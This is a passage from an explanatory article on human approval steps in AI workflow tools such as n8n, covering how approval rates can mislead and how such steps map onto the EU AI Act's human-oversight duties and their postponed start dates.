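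n8n suggests using approval rates to decide when to ask less often. If an approver accepts 99% of a workflow's outputs, n8n calls this a strong signal that the step can run on its own with occasional spot checks. But the same rate can have very different causes. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the employee catches them all, the approval rate is 99%. If 3% are wrong and the employee catches a third of them, the rate is also 99%, and two wrong refunds in every hundred go out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, and doesn't prove that the user wants the agent to decide alone in future.

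The shop could tell the two cases apart by occasionally sending the employee deliberately wrong requests, with the payment disconnected, and recording how many the employee rejects. It could use the same test to learn whether a new message layout helps.

n8n also proposes combining 50 separate requests into one digest, with buttons for each item. This reduces interruptions, but the approver still has 50 decisions to make. Reviewing a plan before the agent starts, which the *Singapore Consensus* lists among the alternatives, could replace several decisions with one. That works best when the agent has to follow the plan, as it does when an engine runs a fixed workflow.

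### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

An approval button alone does not meet the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. A shop's refund system would probably not count as high-risk, but someone could use the same visual builder to make a workflow that ranks job applicants. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment as a high-risk field.

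Suppose such a workflow pauses for a recruiter's approval before it rejects anyone. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the people who oversee a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An approval step helps with some more than others:

| Duty | What the approval step provides | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour | One proposed rejection at a time | Error rates, training and records of many runs |
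| Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing by itself | Training, and tests with planted mistakes |
| Interpret the output correctly | A place to show the application beside the ranking | An explanation of what the ranking means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A Reject button | A way to undo decisions already made |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A pause in one run | A way to stop every run without leaving tasks half done |

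The approval step best fits the duty to override, because the recruiter can refuse a proposed rejection before the applicant hears about it. It fits the duty to stop the system less well, because refusing one rejection leaves the workflow running for every other applicant. If the workflow takes a route that skips the approval step, the recruiter has no chance to refuse.

Monitoring is difficult even for a recruiter who reads everything. If the model ranks older applicants slightly lower, each proposed rejection may look reasonable, and the pattern will appear only when someone compares hundreds of them. To make that comparison, the company would need traces of past runs.

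The law requires the system's provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes they must catch. A recruiter could understand automation bias and still approve a bad ranking after eight seconds.

Other provisions cover some of what an approval node can't supply. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who has to make hundreds of decisions a day and has no power to delay them probably wouldn't meet that requirement.

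For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A workflow builder can draw the two checks as approval nodes, followed by a step that waits for both. The diagram wouldn't show whether the second person can see the first person's answer, and seeing it would make the checks less independent.

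The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a recent amendment postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, no enforcement decisions under Article 14 will show how closely regulators expect an approver to read.
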